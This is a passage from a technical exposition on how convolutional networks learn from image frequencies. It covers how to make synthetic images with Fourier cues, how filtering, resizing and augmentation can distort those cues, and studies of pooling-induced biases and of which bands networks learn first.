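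The linear calculation uses only variances and the correlation of each wave with the label, so it cannot describe learning from phase. It also follows each wave separately, whereas kernel accounts of shortcuts deal with competing cues. The eigenvalue calculations all concern fully connected networks. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral methods* that the filters in a convolutional network act on the frequencies of the image, not on those of the function the network computes. Convolution could therefore favour some image frequencies over others even on whitened data.

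## How images with a chosen frequency cue are made

In photographs, the coarse waves also have the largest variance, and nobody knows in advance which waves predict the label. An experimenter who builds images from their Fourier coefficients can separately set each wave's variance and how well it predicts the label. This takes only a few lines of code, but ordinary steps such as resizing, rounding and cropping can move the cue to another frequency or leak the label into parts of the image where the experimenter didn't put it.

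### One image, step by step

The example is a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, labelled +1 or −1. The only cue is a set of diagonal stripes, and the label determines whether a bright or a dark stripe passes through the top-left pixel. The method comes from *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), but the grey levels here are invented.

1. Choose the frequency. Four cycles across and three down, written (4, 3), lies at distance 5 from the centre of the spectrum. Neighbouring bright stripes are 32/5 = 6.4 pixels apart.

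2. Set the amplitude and phase. Start with a 32 by 32 table of zeros for the coefficients. An average brightness of 128 needs 1,024 × 128 = 131,072 at (0, 0). A wave that swings 8 grey levels above and below the mean needs 512 × 8 = 4,096 at (4, 3). For the label −1, the phase is 180° and the entry is −4,096.

3. Impose the symmetry that keeps pixels real. The mirrored frequency (−4, −3), which programs store at position (28, 29), must hold the complex conjugate, in this case 4,096 again. Without it the inverse transform returns complex numbers, and discarding their imaginary parts leaves a wave of half the intended strength.

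4. Invert the transform. The pixel in column $x$ and row $y$ is $128 + 8\cos(2\pi(4x+3y)/32)$. The top row reads 136, 133.66, 128, 122.34, 120, 122.34, 128, 133.66, four times over, and the next row starts at 134.65.

5. Add noise, for instance an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation 16 at every pixel. By chance, the noise contains a little of the wave itself. A typical draw changes the wave's swing by about 0.7 grey levels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues subtract this part from the noise, so that the cue has exactly the same strength in every image.

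6. Normalise. Subtract 128 and divide by 17, the standard deviation of the pixels, using the same two numbers for every image. The wave now swings 0.47 either side of zero and accounts for 11% of the variance.

Subtracting the overlap in step 5 can decide whether the task is solvable. In one of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' settings, the noise is so strong that the wave holds about one part in 9,200 of an image's energy. Removing the overlap lets a linear rule based on the wave classify every image correctly, whereas the best possible classifier would be right only 63% of the time if the overlap were left in.

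The size of a coefficient depends on the software's scaling convention. By default, NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, divides by the number of pixels only in the inverse transform. Its "ortho" option splits the division between the forward and inverse transforms, which changes the 4,096 above to 128. A published amplitude is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states the convention.

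Four frequencies on this grid are their own mirror images: (0, 0), (16, 0), (0, 16) and (16, 16). Their coefficients must be real, so their phase can only be 0° or 180°. For the finest vertical stripes, for example, changing the phase can swap bright and dark but cannot move the stripes by half a pixel. A complete set of real waves for the grid therefore has 514 cosines and only 510 sines.

### What the maker controls

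The table starts from the image above and varies one setting at a time.

| Setting | Change | Effect | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | (4, 3) to (8, 6) | Stripes 3.2 pixels apart instead of 6.4 | Direction and energy |
| Orientation | (4, 3) to (5, 0) | Diagonal stripes become vertical | Stripe spacing and energy |
| Amplitude | Swing of 8 to 16 | Wave's share of the variance rises from 11% to 33% | Position of the stripes |
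| Phase | 0° to 90° | Stripes move by a quarter of their spacing | All amplitudes |
| Number of waves | 1 to 8, equally strong | Stripes become blotches, and the cue has 8 times the energy | Strength of each wave |
| Noise level | 16 to 32 | Wave's share of the variance falls from 11% to 3% | The wave itself |
| Agreement with the label | 100% to 95% of images | Predictivity falls | The strength of the wave in each image |

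To compare one wave with eight at equal energy, the maker has to divide each amplitude by √8, about 2.8.

Frequency is also harder to vary alone than the table suggests, because the background's strength can depend on frequency too. The example uses white noise, which has the same average power at every frequency. *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization* (Galerne, Gousseau and Morel, 2011) uses a method for textures that can also make a more photograph-like background. It keeps the amplitudes of a real image and randomises the phases, respecting the same symmetry. If those amplitudes fall as one over frequency, moving the cue from radius 5 to radius 10 halves the background amplitude around it. The cue is then finer and also easier to detect, unless the maker halves its amplitude too.

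Some experimenters plant cues by editing pixels directly, which gives less control over their frequency. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) marks one of two classes of face photographs by multiplying pixel values by 0.9 every two rows and adding a white square of 15 by 15 pixels at a random place. The rows are meant as a high-frequency cue and the square as a low-frequency one, but both cues contain low and high frequencies. Darkening half the rows by 10% also lowers the average brightness by 5%, which is a cue at frequency zero, and the square's sharp edges contain high frequencies.

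### Three ways to attach the label

In the worked example, the label is the sign of a wave. Every image in one class contains the wave with the same phase, and every image in the other class contains its negative. Averaging the images in a class removes the noise and leaves the wave, so a linear classifier can solve the task from the sign of an image's overlap with the wave, as with the column rule. Total energy doesn't distinguish the classes because a wave and its negative have the same energy.

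The label can instead depend on whether a band is present. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* divides the spectrum of a 32 by 32 image evenly into four bands, B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and builds each image from at least eight waves. The probability of picking a wave at radius $r$ is proportional to $1/(r+1)$, which imitates the dominance of low frequencies in photographs. There are four datasets, one for each band. In the B1 dataset, the classes are:

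- C0: waves from B2, B3 and B4, plus a fixed pattern of eight diagonal waves, (1, 1), (3, 3) and so on up to (15, 15)
- C1: waves from B2, B3 and B4
- C2: waves from all four bands
- C3: waves from B1 only

The other datasets give B2, B3 or B4 the role of B1. The maker removes the diagonal waves from every class except C0.

A linear classifier can detect a band if the band's phases are the same in every image, because the class averages then differ. If the maker draws new random phases for each image, the band's overlap with any fixed pattern is positive as often as negative, and the averages no longer differ. At best, a linear rule then detects half of the images with the band and correctly rejects all those without it, so its accuracy on two equally common classes cannot exceed 75%. A rule that sums the squared overlaps measures the band's energy and can do much better.

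If one class has an extra band added to the others, total energy also predicts the label. Suppose each band has one unit of energy. Images with four bands then have four units in total, and images with three bands have three. Scaling the three-band images up to four units removes the difference in total energy but raises each of their bands to 1.33 units, so any one band then predicts the label. Giving each class a different band of equal energy avoids both problems, although the label then depends on two bands instead of one.

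The subtlest option puts the label in the phases and leaves the amplitudes unchanged. Reversing a wave's sign is already a phase shift of 180°, but it is easy to detect because all images of a class share the same phase. Ricci and colleagues start from Gaussian noise, in which every phase is equally likely. Adding a constant to such phases changes nothing, since they remain equally likely. For one class they therefore replace the phase $\varphi$ of a single wave by

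$$\psi = \varphi + \varepsilon \sin\varphi + U,$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the change and $U$ is 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° at random. The mirrored coefficient gets the opposite phase, and the wave cannot be one of those that are their own mirror image.

With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the value Ricci and colleagues use in their simulations, the sine term pushes half of all phases to within about 21° of 180°. This alone would alter the correlations between pixels, but the random quarter turns undo that by spreading the cluster evenly over four positions. About 68% of the phases then lie within 21° of a multiple of 90°, against 47% in the unmodified class. The two classes have the same mean, pairwise correlations and energy. A linear classifier therefore stays within a few points of chance, and measuring the energy of each band doesn't separate the classes either.

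| | Sign of a wave | Presence of a band, random phases | Altered phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a linear classifier solve it? | Yes | No, at most 75% | No, close to chance |
| Does total energy reveal the label? | No | Yes, unless matched | No |
| Lowest order of statistics that differs | First | Second | Fourth |

The three constructions therefore differ in difficulty even at the same image frequency. If a network learns a low-frequency sign before a high-frequency phase pattern, the reason may be the type of label rather than the frequency.

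Ricci and colleagues also make a photographic version of the phase task. They take pictures of two textures and give each picture of the first the amplitudes of a picture of the second, so that only the phases distinguish the classes. For their ImageNet experiment, they set the mean image of each class to zero, which removes the difference in averages that a linear rule could use.

### Filter edges and image borders

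Adding separate waves together produces an exact frequency band, but many experiments filter existing photographs instead. The simplest filter has a sharp cut-off, which *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) places at a radius of 40. This filter produces ripples, known as ringing, near a sharp edge in the picture and overshoots by about 9% of the edge's height. The ripples contain only frequencies that the filter lets through, but they add visible structure that the photograph did not have, with a spacing set by the cut-off.

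The remedy is a gradual cut-off. A Butterworth low-pass filter of order $n$ multiplies the coefficients at radius $r$ by

$$B(r) = \frac{1}{1 + (r/r_c)^{2n}},$$

where $r_c$ is the cut-off. At order 2 it keeps 94% of the amplitude at half the cut-off, 50% at the cut-off and 6% at twice the cut-off. Higher orders separate the bands better but ring more. A Gaussian filter hardly rings, but its high-pass version lets through 16% of the amplitude at half the cut-off, against 6% for the Butterworth filter. In photographs this leak matters because the low frequencies are so strong.

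In *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020) tested how the choice of filter affects people's ability to name the type of scene in briefly shown photographs. With a sharp filter, people did better on the low-pass images. With a Gaussian filter, they did better on the high-pass images, probably because the filter let some low frequencies through. With Butterworth filters, there was no clear difference, and Perfetto and colleagues recommend a second-order one. Networks may respond differently from people, but for both, a result that changes with the filter's shape is weak evidence about frequency.

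Image borders cause a different problem. Galerne (2022) explains in *Random fields for texture synthesis* that the discrete Fourier transform treats an image as one tile in an endless repeating pattern, so the right edge adjoins the left. A wave with four cycles across the image continues smoothly over the join, but one with 4.5 cycles breaks there, and the transform records about 40% of its power at four cycles, 40% at five and the rest elsewhere. Using a whole number of cycles avoids this problem in synthetic waves.

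Opposite edges of a photograph almost never match. The jump between them adds power along the horizontal and vertical axes of the spectrum, and filtering smears one edge into the other. Perfetto and colleagues mention padding the picture with zeros or mirroring it at its edges. Desolneux, Moisan and Ronsin (2012), in *Représentation parcimonieuse des textures à phase aléatoire*, replace the image with its "periodic component", a version without the jump.

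### Clipping, rounding and compression

Ordinary image files hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Clipping pixels to that range is a non-linear operation, so it can create frequencies that the maker didn't put in. For example, clipping a (4, 3) wave with an amplitude of 160 grey levels around a mean of 127.5 flattens its crests and troughs. This adds a wave at (12, 9), three times the original frequency, with an amplitude of about 12 grey levels, which is stronger than the whole cue in the worked example.

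Rounding does the same on a smaller scale. The top row of the example becomes 136, 134, 128, 122, 120, 122, 128, 134. This strengthens its four-cycle wave by 0.24 grey levels and adds a twelve-cycle wave with an amplitude of 0.24 grey levels. Without noise, rounding removes any cue that swings less than half a grey level around a whole number. With noise of several grey levels, the cue survives on average, because the noise pushes pixels over the rounding threshold slightly more often where the wave is bright.

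Both problems go away if the maker keeps the images as decimal numbers. If files are necessary, the swing and the noise should be small enough to avoid clipping, and the format should be lossless, such as PNG. JPEG discards information mainly at high frequencies, where losses do the most harm to this kind of experiment. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) point out in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that even JPEG's top quality setting is not lossless.

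Parmar and colleagues measured the damage from rounding and JPEG compression with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses a trained network to measure how different two sets of images are. Rounding changed the score by less than 0.01. Saving face photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, a common default, gave a distance of 21 from the originals, while the output of a strong image generator scored about 3. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) combines the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another in each test image, and saves the results as JPEGs at quality 100. The compression damage at that setting is probably slight, but saving the images as PNGs would have avoided it.

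### Resizing

Shrinking an image by keeping every second pixel turns fine waves into coarser ones, an effect known as aliasing. When a 64-pixel row shrinks to 32 pixels, a wave of 28 cycles becomes indistinguishable from one of 4 cycles, because the remaining pixels are too far apart to show the difference. In two dimensions, the wave (28, 3) becomes (−4, 3), so the stripes get wider and lean the other way. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) illustrates this reversal with diagonal stripes.

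The remedy is to blur the image before discarding pixels, with a wider blur for a greater reduction in size. Parmar and colleagues found in 2021 that the Python imaging library PIL did this, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not by default. According to its current documentation, PyTorch's *Resize* function has applied the blur by default since version 0.17, but only for the bilinear and bicubic methods. Nearest-neighbour resizing still has no blur. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) gives an extreme case, in which a 6 by 6 test pattern came out entirely black in one library and entirely white in another.

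It is safest to make synthetic images at their final size. However the images are made, aliasing can still occur inside the network, because pooling layers also discard positions and can fold one frequency onto another.

### Normalisation, crops and flips

Dividing each image by its own standard deviation lets a cue at one frequency affect the image at every other frequency. Suppose the label is whether the (4, 3) wave is present, and the noise has a standard deviation of 16. Adding the wave raises the image's standard deviation to 17. After each image is divided by its own value, the noise is about 6% weaker at every frequency in the images with the wave, so a network could get some information about the label without using the cue's frequency. Dividing all images by one fixed number avoids this.

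Normalising each image makes sense in one case, when comparing low-pass and high-pass images shown separately. High-pass photographs have much less contrast, so a viewer may fail on them for that reason alone. In another of Perfetto and colleagues' experiments, people named 17% of the high-pass scenes correctly and 49% of the low-pass ones. With contrast equalised, the figures were 54% and 52% respectively.

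Random crops and flips are standard in training because they don't change what a photograph shows, but they do change a planted wave. Moving the example image four pixels sideways shifts its four-cycle wave by half a cycle, which turns a +1 image into a −1 image. A common recipe for 32 by 32 photographs is to pad the borders and shift the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. Averaged over the 81 possible positions, and ignoring the padding, only about 2% of the cue remains, with its sign reversed. Shifts also blur the clusters of phases in Ricci and colleagues' construction. They don't change the energy in a band if the image wraps around, so the presence of a band is the most robust of the three labels.

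A left-right flip turns (4, 3) into (−4, 3), which is a different wave at the same radius. For the finest vertical stripes, the flip swaps the even and odd columns, which reverses the label under the column rule. An experimenter can keep these augmentations by applying them to the background before adding the cue.

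## Experiments with a single planted cue

If datasets differ only in the frequency of a single planted cue, any difference in learning must come from the network or the way it trains. Two studies based on this idea seem to disagree. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have built-in biases toward certain image frequencies. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* concludes that networks can learn low or high frequencies first, depending on which best separate the classes.

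### One wave at a time

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues build each image as

$$x = \varepsilon\, y\, v + w,$$

where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1), $v$ is a single wave scaled to unit length, $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the cue and $w$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction except $v$. Each dataset has 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. In the main experiment, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 3. They made one dataset for each cosine wave on the grid, and the sine waves gave similar results.

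These datasets differ only by a rotation of the pixel coordinates, so a learner that treats all directions alike must do equally well on all of them. The theories from the section on smooth functions do not predict a difference between the waves either. In each dataset, a single plane separates the classes, so the function frequency is always as low as possible. The variance is 1 along the cue and 9 in every other direction, whatever the cue's image frequency.

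A classifier that flips the sign of the −1 images, averages the whole training set and uses the result as a template would reach only about 64% accuracy on new images, because noise remains in the template. A better linear method can solve the task, because the label is exactly proportional to the image's overlap with $v$, and 10,000 images provide more than enough equations to find 1,024 pixel weights. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, was nearly perfect at every frequency and noise level.

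Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the convolutional networks LeNet (a small network from the 1990s), VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 for 20 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. All except LeNet fitted almost 100% of the training images, but their accuracy on new images depended heavily on the frequency of the cue. DenseNet-121, the deepest of them, generalised for only a few waves and, for the other waves, memorised the training images using the noise.

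The results, published as colour maps with one pixel per wave, form a different pattern for each network, and accuracy does not fall steadily as frequency rises. In a summary of the work, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe most of these networks as preferring mostly low frequencies. Without noise, every network except LeNet generalised at all frequencies, and the failures grew as the noise increased.

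The networks showed a similar preference in training time. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reduced the noise to $\sigma = 0.5$ and counted the steps each network needed to reach a small training loss. Some waves took much longer than others, so frequency affected how early a network learned the cue as well as whether it could learn a rule that worked on new images.

They then removed the pooling layers, which shrink an image inside the network by combining neighbouring values, and enlarged the final fully connected layer to match. The networks now generalised at every frequency. Removing pooling gives a network more weights, so the original failures cannot simply be overfitting by a network that is too large. But pooling cannot be the only source of the preferences, because the original networks all used it and failed on different waves.

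### Pooling mixes the cue with noise

Pooling can destroy the cue. A simple example is a row of eight pixels that a pooling layer averages in pairs, leaving four.

Averaging neighbours weakens a wave with $\ell$ cycles by the factor $\cos(\pi\ell/8)$. The four remaining values are also too few to distinguish $\ell$ cycles from $4-\ell$ cycles, which is the aliasing that occurs when an image shrinks. Noise at $4-\ell$ cycles therefore lands on top of the cue, weakened by its own factor, $\sin(\pi\ell/8)$. The ratio of cue to noise becomes $\varepsilon\cos(\pi\ell/8)$ to $\sigma\sin(\pi\ell/8)$, and the best accuracy that any classifier can reach after pooling is

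$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\cot\frac{\pi\ell}{8}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, this gives:

| Cycles in the row | Share of the cue's amplitude kept | Share of the overlapping noise kept | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 92% | 38% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 71% | 71% | 63.1% |
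| 3 | 38% | 92% | 55.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Before pooling, a linear classifier could have scored 100% on all five.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove a general version for averaging over $S$ neighbours. Let $m_\ell$ be the factor by which averaging weakens wave $\ell$, and let $N_\ell$ be the sum of the squared factors of the $S-1$ other waves that pooling mixes with it. The best accuracy is then

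$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\gamma_\ell}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right), \qquad \gamma_\ell = m_\ell\sqrt{\frac{S}{N_\ell}}.$$

For pairs, $S$ is 2 and $\gamma_\ell$ equals $\sqrt2\cot(\pi\ell/8)$. The factors of $\sqrt2$ cancel, giving the same formula as the direct calculation. For wider windows, the theorem gives a larger constant than the direct calculation, so the accuracies it predicts are somewhat too high, but the ranking of the frequencies stays the same.

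In this example, pooling acts directly on the image, but in a real network convolutional layers usually come first. They could filter out the overlapping noise before pooling mixes it with the cue, preserving most of the information. The calculation therefore shows what pooling does if the earlier layers don't remove this noise, and a second mechanism explains why they might not.

### Pooling makes some filters slow to learn

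The second mechanism concerns optimisation. In a simplified linear network, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give each frequency its own adjustable gain. These gains represent a stack of convolutional layers. A fixed pooling filter then multiplies wave $k$ by $m_k$, subsampling mixes the frequencies, and a final layer of weights produces the output. This network can do equally well at any frequency that pooling does not remove completely, by raising the gain at the cue's frequency to cancel the pooling filter's effect there and setting every other gain to zero.

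Gradient descent may take a long time to find that solution. Pooling scales the effect of each gain on the output by $m_k$, so the curvature of the loss along that gain is proportional to $m_k^2$. The largest curvature in any direction limits the learning rate, since steps that are too large overshoot. Much of that curvature comes from noise at the frequencies that pooling lets through best. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore compare the curvature due to the cue with the largest curvature due to the noise:

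$$\zeta(\ell) = \frac{\varepsilon^2 m_\ell^2}{\sigma^2 \max_k m_k^2}.$$

When this ratio is well above 1, the model fits the cue quickly at a suitable learning rate. Learning is slow when the ratio is around 1 or below.

In the eight-pixel example with $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise level of the timing experiment, $\zeta$ is 4 for zero cycles, 3.4 for one, 2 for two, 0.6 for three and 0 for four. A cue with three cycles has about a sixth of the curvature of a cue with one, even though both are equally strong in the image. In this model, pooling has the same effect as weakening the fine waves in the data. In the earlier calculation for photographs, a linear model learned fine waves slowly because the photographs varied little along them. Here the architecture creates a similar imbalance that is absent from the images.

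### Preferred directions of an untrained network

Single waves are a convenient set of directions to test, but an architecture's preferences need not line up with them. Random directions are no help: nearly all of them gave the same accuracy, presumably because each one mixes the whole range of frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead calculate a network's preferred directions, which they call neural anisotropy directions, without training it:

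1. Draw random starting weights for the architecture.
2. Choose any input image and measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes. This list of changes is the gradient with respect to the input.
3. Repeat with many other random draws of the weights.
4. Find the principal components of the collected gradients and rank them by variance.

The first component is the direction along which the outputs of random networks tend to change most. In step 2, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had to change each pixel by 100 units in both directions because exact derivatives did not give meaningful results. They suggest the large steps smooth over very local fluctuations in the function.

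The method relies on the fact that a network can separate two classes along a direction $v$ only if its output changes along $v$. Let $C$ be the average of $\nabla_x f\,\nabla_x f^T$ over random weights. For any threshold $\eta$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P\bigl((v^T \nabla_x f)^2 \ge \eta\bigr) \le \frac{v^T C v}{\eta}.$$

If $v^T C v$ is small, few random networks respond strongly to $v$, and solutions that use $v$ are rare. The inequality guarantees nothing about directions where $v^T C v$ is large, so the method needed an experimental check.

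For simple architectures, the calculation can be done by hand. In the linear model of pooling, $C$ is diagonal in the Fourier basis with entries proportional to $m_k^2$, so the preferred directions are the waves, ranked by how strongly pooling passes them. For logistic regression, $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so no direction is preferred. The same holds for a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers, and it generalised for every direction they tried.

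They then repeated the main experiment with each network's own preferred directions in place of the waves. Accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last, which it had not done when they ordered the cues by frequency. Many of these directions are not single waves. ResNet-18's look like combs of isolated spikes in the Fourier spectrum, and DenseNet-121's do not run in order from low to high frequency. So "low frequencies first" only roughly describes what these architectures prefer. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that kernel theory, which also gives the learning rates for smooth functions, can explain the preferred directions.

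A network mainly needs more data when the cue is late in the ranking. ResNet-18 needed few training images when the cue lay along an early direction and many more when it lay along a late one, but with enough images it generalised perfectly in both cases. The failures at 10,000 images therefore do not prove that the network cannot represent the rule.

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the ranking matters for photographs too. In the first, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added to every training photograph a weak artificial cue that revealed its class, then tested ResNet-18 on unmodified photographs. When the cue lay along the most preferred directions, the network did very badly, so it had relied on the cue and learned little else. When a cue of the same strength lay along the least preferred directions, accuracy was close to normal.

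The second experiment reversed the photographs' coordinates in the basis of preferred directions, so that content along the first direction moved to the last and vice versa. This loses no information, and the networks still fitted almost all of the training images. But their accuracy on new images, transformed in the same way, was much lower than on ordinary CIFAR-10. These architectures are evidently well suited to the way content is ordinarily arranged in photographs.

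### Four datasets with different frequency bands

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang and colleagues approach the problem through the data. They use the four synthetic datasets described in the previous section, with these bands in each class (C0 also has the diagonal pattern):

| Dataset | C3 | C0 and C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Only B1 | All except B1 | All four |
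| B2 | Only B2 | All except B2 | All four |
| B3 | Only B3 | All except B3 | All four |
| B4 | Only B4 | All except B4 | All four |

The constant in front of the $1/(r+1)$ sampling rule is a sum over radii, which suggests the rule gives the probability of each radius. If so, about half of the waves in a four-band image come from B1 and about a tenth from B4.

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on each dataset and calculated an F1 score for every class over the first 500 training steps. The score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's images that the network finds. A network that puts every image into one class has perfect recall for that class but poor precision, which keeps its F1 score low.

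In all four datasets, C3 had the highest score in the first steps, followed by C0. Wang and colleagues found that AlexNet, ResNet-9 and VGG-16 also learned C3 most easily. In the B4 dataset, the images in C3 contain only the highest band. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks first learn whichever frequencies are most distinctive, low or high, and report supporting evidence from early training on photographs.

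### What makes the easy class easy

The scores show that the networks recognised C3 early, but not which frequencies they used. In the B4 dataset, C3 is the only class that contains B4 alone and the only class without B1. A network that had learned only to detect low-frequency energy could identify C3 perfectly by assigning every image without such energy to that class.

The presence of B4 is a worse cue for C3 than the absence of B1, because C2 contains B4 too. If the classes are equally common and a network assigns every image containing B4 to C3, it identifies every C3 image, but only half of the images it assigns to C3 belong there, so its F1 score is 0.67. A network that instead assigns every image without B1 to C3 scores 1.

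The same problem affects the other datasets. In each one, C3 shares its own band with C2, but it is the only class that lacks any of the other three bands. Missing B1 identifies C3 in the B2, B3 and B4 datasets, and missing B2 identifies it in the B1 dataset, where C3 consists of B1. A network that always started with the lowest useful band would therefore learn C3 early in all four datasets, as the networks did. The result is equally compatible with high frequencies coming first in the B4 dataset and with low frequencies coming first in every dataset.

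Wang and colleagues also ran band-stop tests, in which they removed two of the four frequency bands from the test images to see which frequencies the trained networks used. The table gives the changes for ResNet-18, in percentage points, relative to the unfiltered test images.

| Dataset | Bands kept | C1 correct | C2 correct | C3 correct | C1 labelled C3 | C2 labelled C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
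| B1 | B1, B4 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| B2 | B2, B4 | +1.0 | −9.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| B3 | B3, B4 | −0.4 | −18.4 | 0.0 | +11.6 | +26.6 |
| B4 | B1, B4 | −47.2 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The B4 test cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the filter keeps B1. After filtering, the images in C0, C1 and C2 still have their low frequencies and those in C3 still have none. Accuracy on C3 had to stay about the same in every dataset, since the filters always keep the only band its images contain.

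The B3 test is more informative because it removes both low bands. The share of C2 images labelled C3 rose by 26.6 percentage points, but these images still contained B3, C3's own band, so either explanation could account for the change. The share of C1 images labelled C3 also rose, by 11.6 points, even though these images contained only B4. This is what one would expect if the network partly used the absence of low frequencies to identify C3. In the other three architectures, the increases were 9 to 20 points for C1 and 26 to 32 points for C2.

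The B2 test is evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. Filtering again left the C1 images with only B4, but just 0.8 points more of them moved to C3, so the trained network for that dataset did not classify every image without B1 as C3. The tests also came after training, so they cannot show which rule a network used in the first 500 steps. A network might first use the absence of low frequencies and later learn a more complicated rule.

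The large drop for C1 in the B4 dataset also shows that the network did not identify C2 just by checking for B4, the highest band. Apart from chance differences between images, the only difference between C1 and C2 in that dataset is that C2 contains B4. Filtering left the C1 images with B1 alone, so they still had no B4, yet the share classified as C2 rose by 38.8 percentage points.

C3 also has the advantage of containing only one band, while the other classes contain three or four. If all bands have equal energy, a C3 image has at most a third of the energy of any other image, so the total-energy cue from the previous section is especially strong here. Wang and colleagues describe C3 as the visually simplest class. They also found that their filter left slightly more energy in C3 than in the other classes at some of the diagonal frequencies it should have removed, which may provide another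 cue outside C3's own band.

A direct test would be to add weak B1 waves to C3 images from the B4 dataset and show them to checkpoints from the first 500 steps. If the network first recognised C3 by its lack of low frequencies, accuracy on C3 should collapse. If it had learned to recognise the high band, accuracy should fall much less. A fair comparison of bands would also need classes with equal numbers of bands and equal energy.

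### How much comes from the architecture and how much from the data

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues hold the task fixed and move its only cue to another frequency. Wang and colleagues compare classes within one dataset, where several frequency bands can identify the same class. Their results support the claim that the data affect which class a network learns first, but do not show that a network learned high image frequencies before low ones.

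In the single-wave datasets, the architecture accounts for essentially all the differences between frequencies. The data do not favour any wave, logistic regression learns all of them easily, and removing pooling eliminates the networks' failures. In photographs, variance is concentrated in the coarse waves, so both the data and the architecture can affect what is learned.

Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, propose a formula for how the two combine. Let $G$ be the gradient covariance of the untrained network, the same matrix whose principal components are the preferred directions, and let $S$ be the covariance of the training images. At the start of training, they argue, the network's sensitivity to its input changes in proportion to

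$$G\,S\,G.$$

For a fully connected network, $G$ is close to a multiple of the identity, so the data alone determine which directions change fastest. For convolutional networks, the architecture scales the data's variance along each direction.

The eight-pixel row shows how large this effect could be. Photographs with power falling as one over frequency squared vary 9 times as much along a one-cycle wave as along a three-cycle wave. Averaging in pairs gives those waves entries of 0.85 and 0.15 in $G$. Since $G$ appears twice in the formula, pooling contributes a factor of about 34, and the combined ratio is about 306 to one. Whitening the photographs would remove only the factor of 9. To cancel the effect of pooling, the data would need to vary 34 times as much along the three-cycle wave as along the one-cycle wave. These figures illustrate the formula for one averaging layer in a very small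 example and are not estimates for any real network.

Movahedi and colleagues prove versions of this relation only for very wide networks with one hidden layer, and the convolutional version also assumes a linear network. For other networks it is a conjecture, which they tested by training a fully connected network, LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer to tell animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. (A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across them.) Early in training, the sensitivity of the fully connected network matched $GSG$ and $S$ equally well, while that of the other three matched $GSG$ much better. To simplify the calculation, Movahedi and colleagues left out the normalisation layers that ResNets and transformers usually have.

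According to their analysis, this initial change does not depend on the labels, so networks probably don't just begin with whichever frequencies best separate the classes. Architecture and variance would determine which directions a network first becomes sensitive to, and the labels would matter more later, as the network narrows down to the features that predict them.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines six tasks with texture images, including the classification of tissue samples, textiles and galaxies. The networks based most of their decisions on a few low frequencies, even though higher frequencies predicted the labels better. This adds strong evidence against the general claim that networks rely on the most predictive frequencies. But it cannot establish whether the architecture or the data caused the preference, because real textures, unlike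 the single-wave images, need not have the same variance at every frequency.

It is still unclear how much the optimiser contributes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained their networks with stochastic gradient descent. The slow learning of weakly pooled waves depends on unequal curvature, so an optimiser such as Muon, which makes steps more equal across directions, might speed up that learning. Such an optimiser could not recover a cue that pooling had already destroyed.

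Function frequency also matters in these experiments. Movahedi and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10 images by applying a linear, quadratic or sinusoidal rule to each image's overlap with a single direction. The networks fitted all the training labels, but accuracy on new images fell as the researchers moved the rule to directions with smaller values in $GSG$, and it fell earlier for more complex rules. A network could therefore learn a simple rule along a direction where it failed to learn a rapidly oscillating one, so the image frequencies it can use depend partly on the complexity of the function it has to learn.

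## Experiments with two competing cues

A dataset with one cue shows whether a network can learn that cue, but not whether it would rely on that cue over another. Testing for a preference requires at least two cues, each of which predicts the label on its own. As with the stars and moons, the cues agree in the training images, so the experimenter has to test the trained network on images where the cues no longer agree.

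### Breaking the agreement

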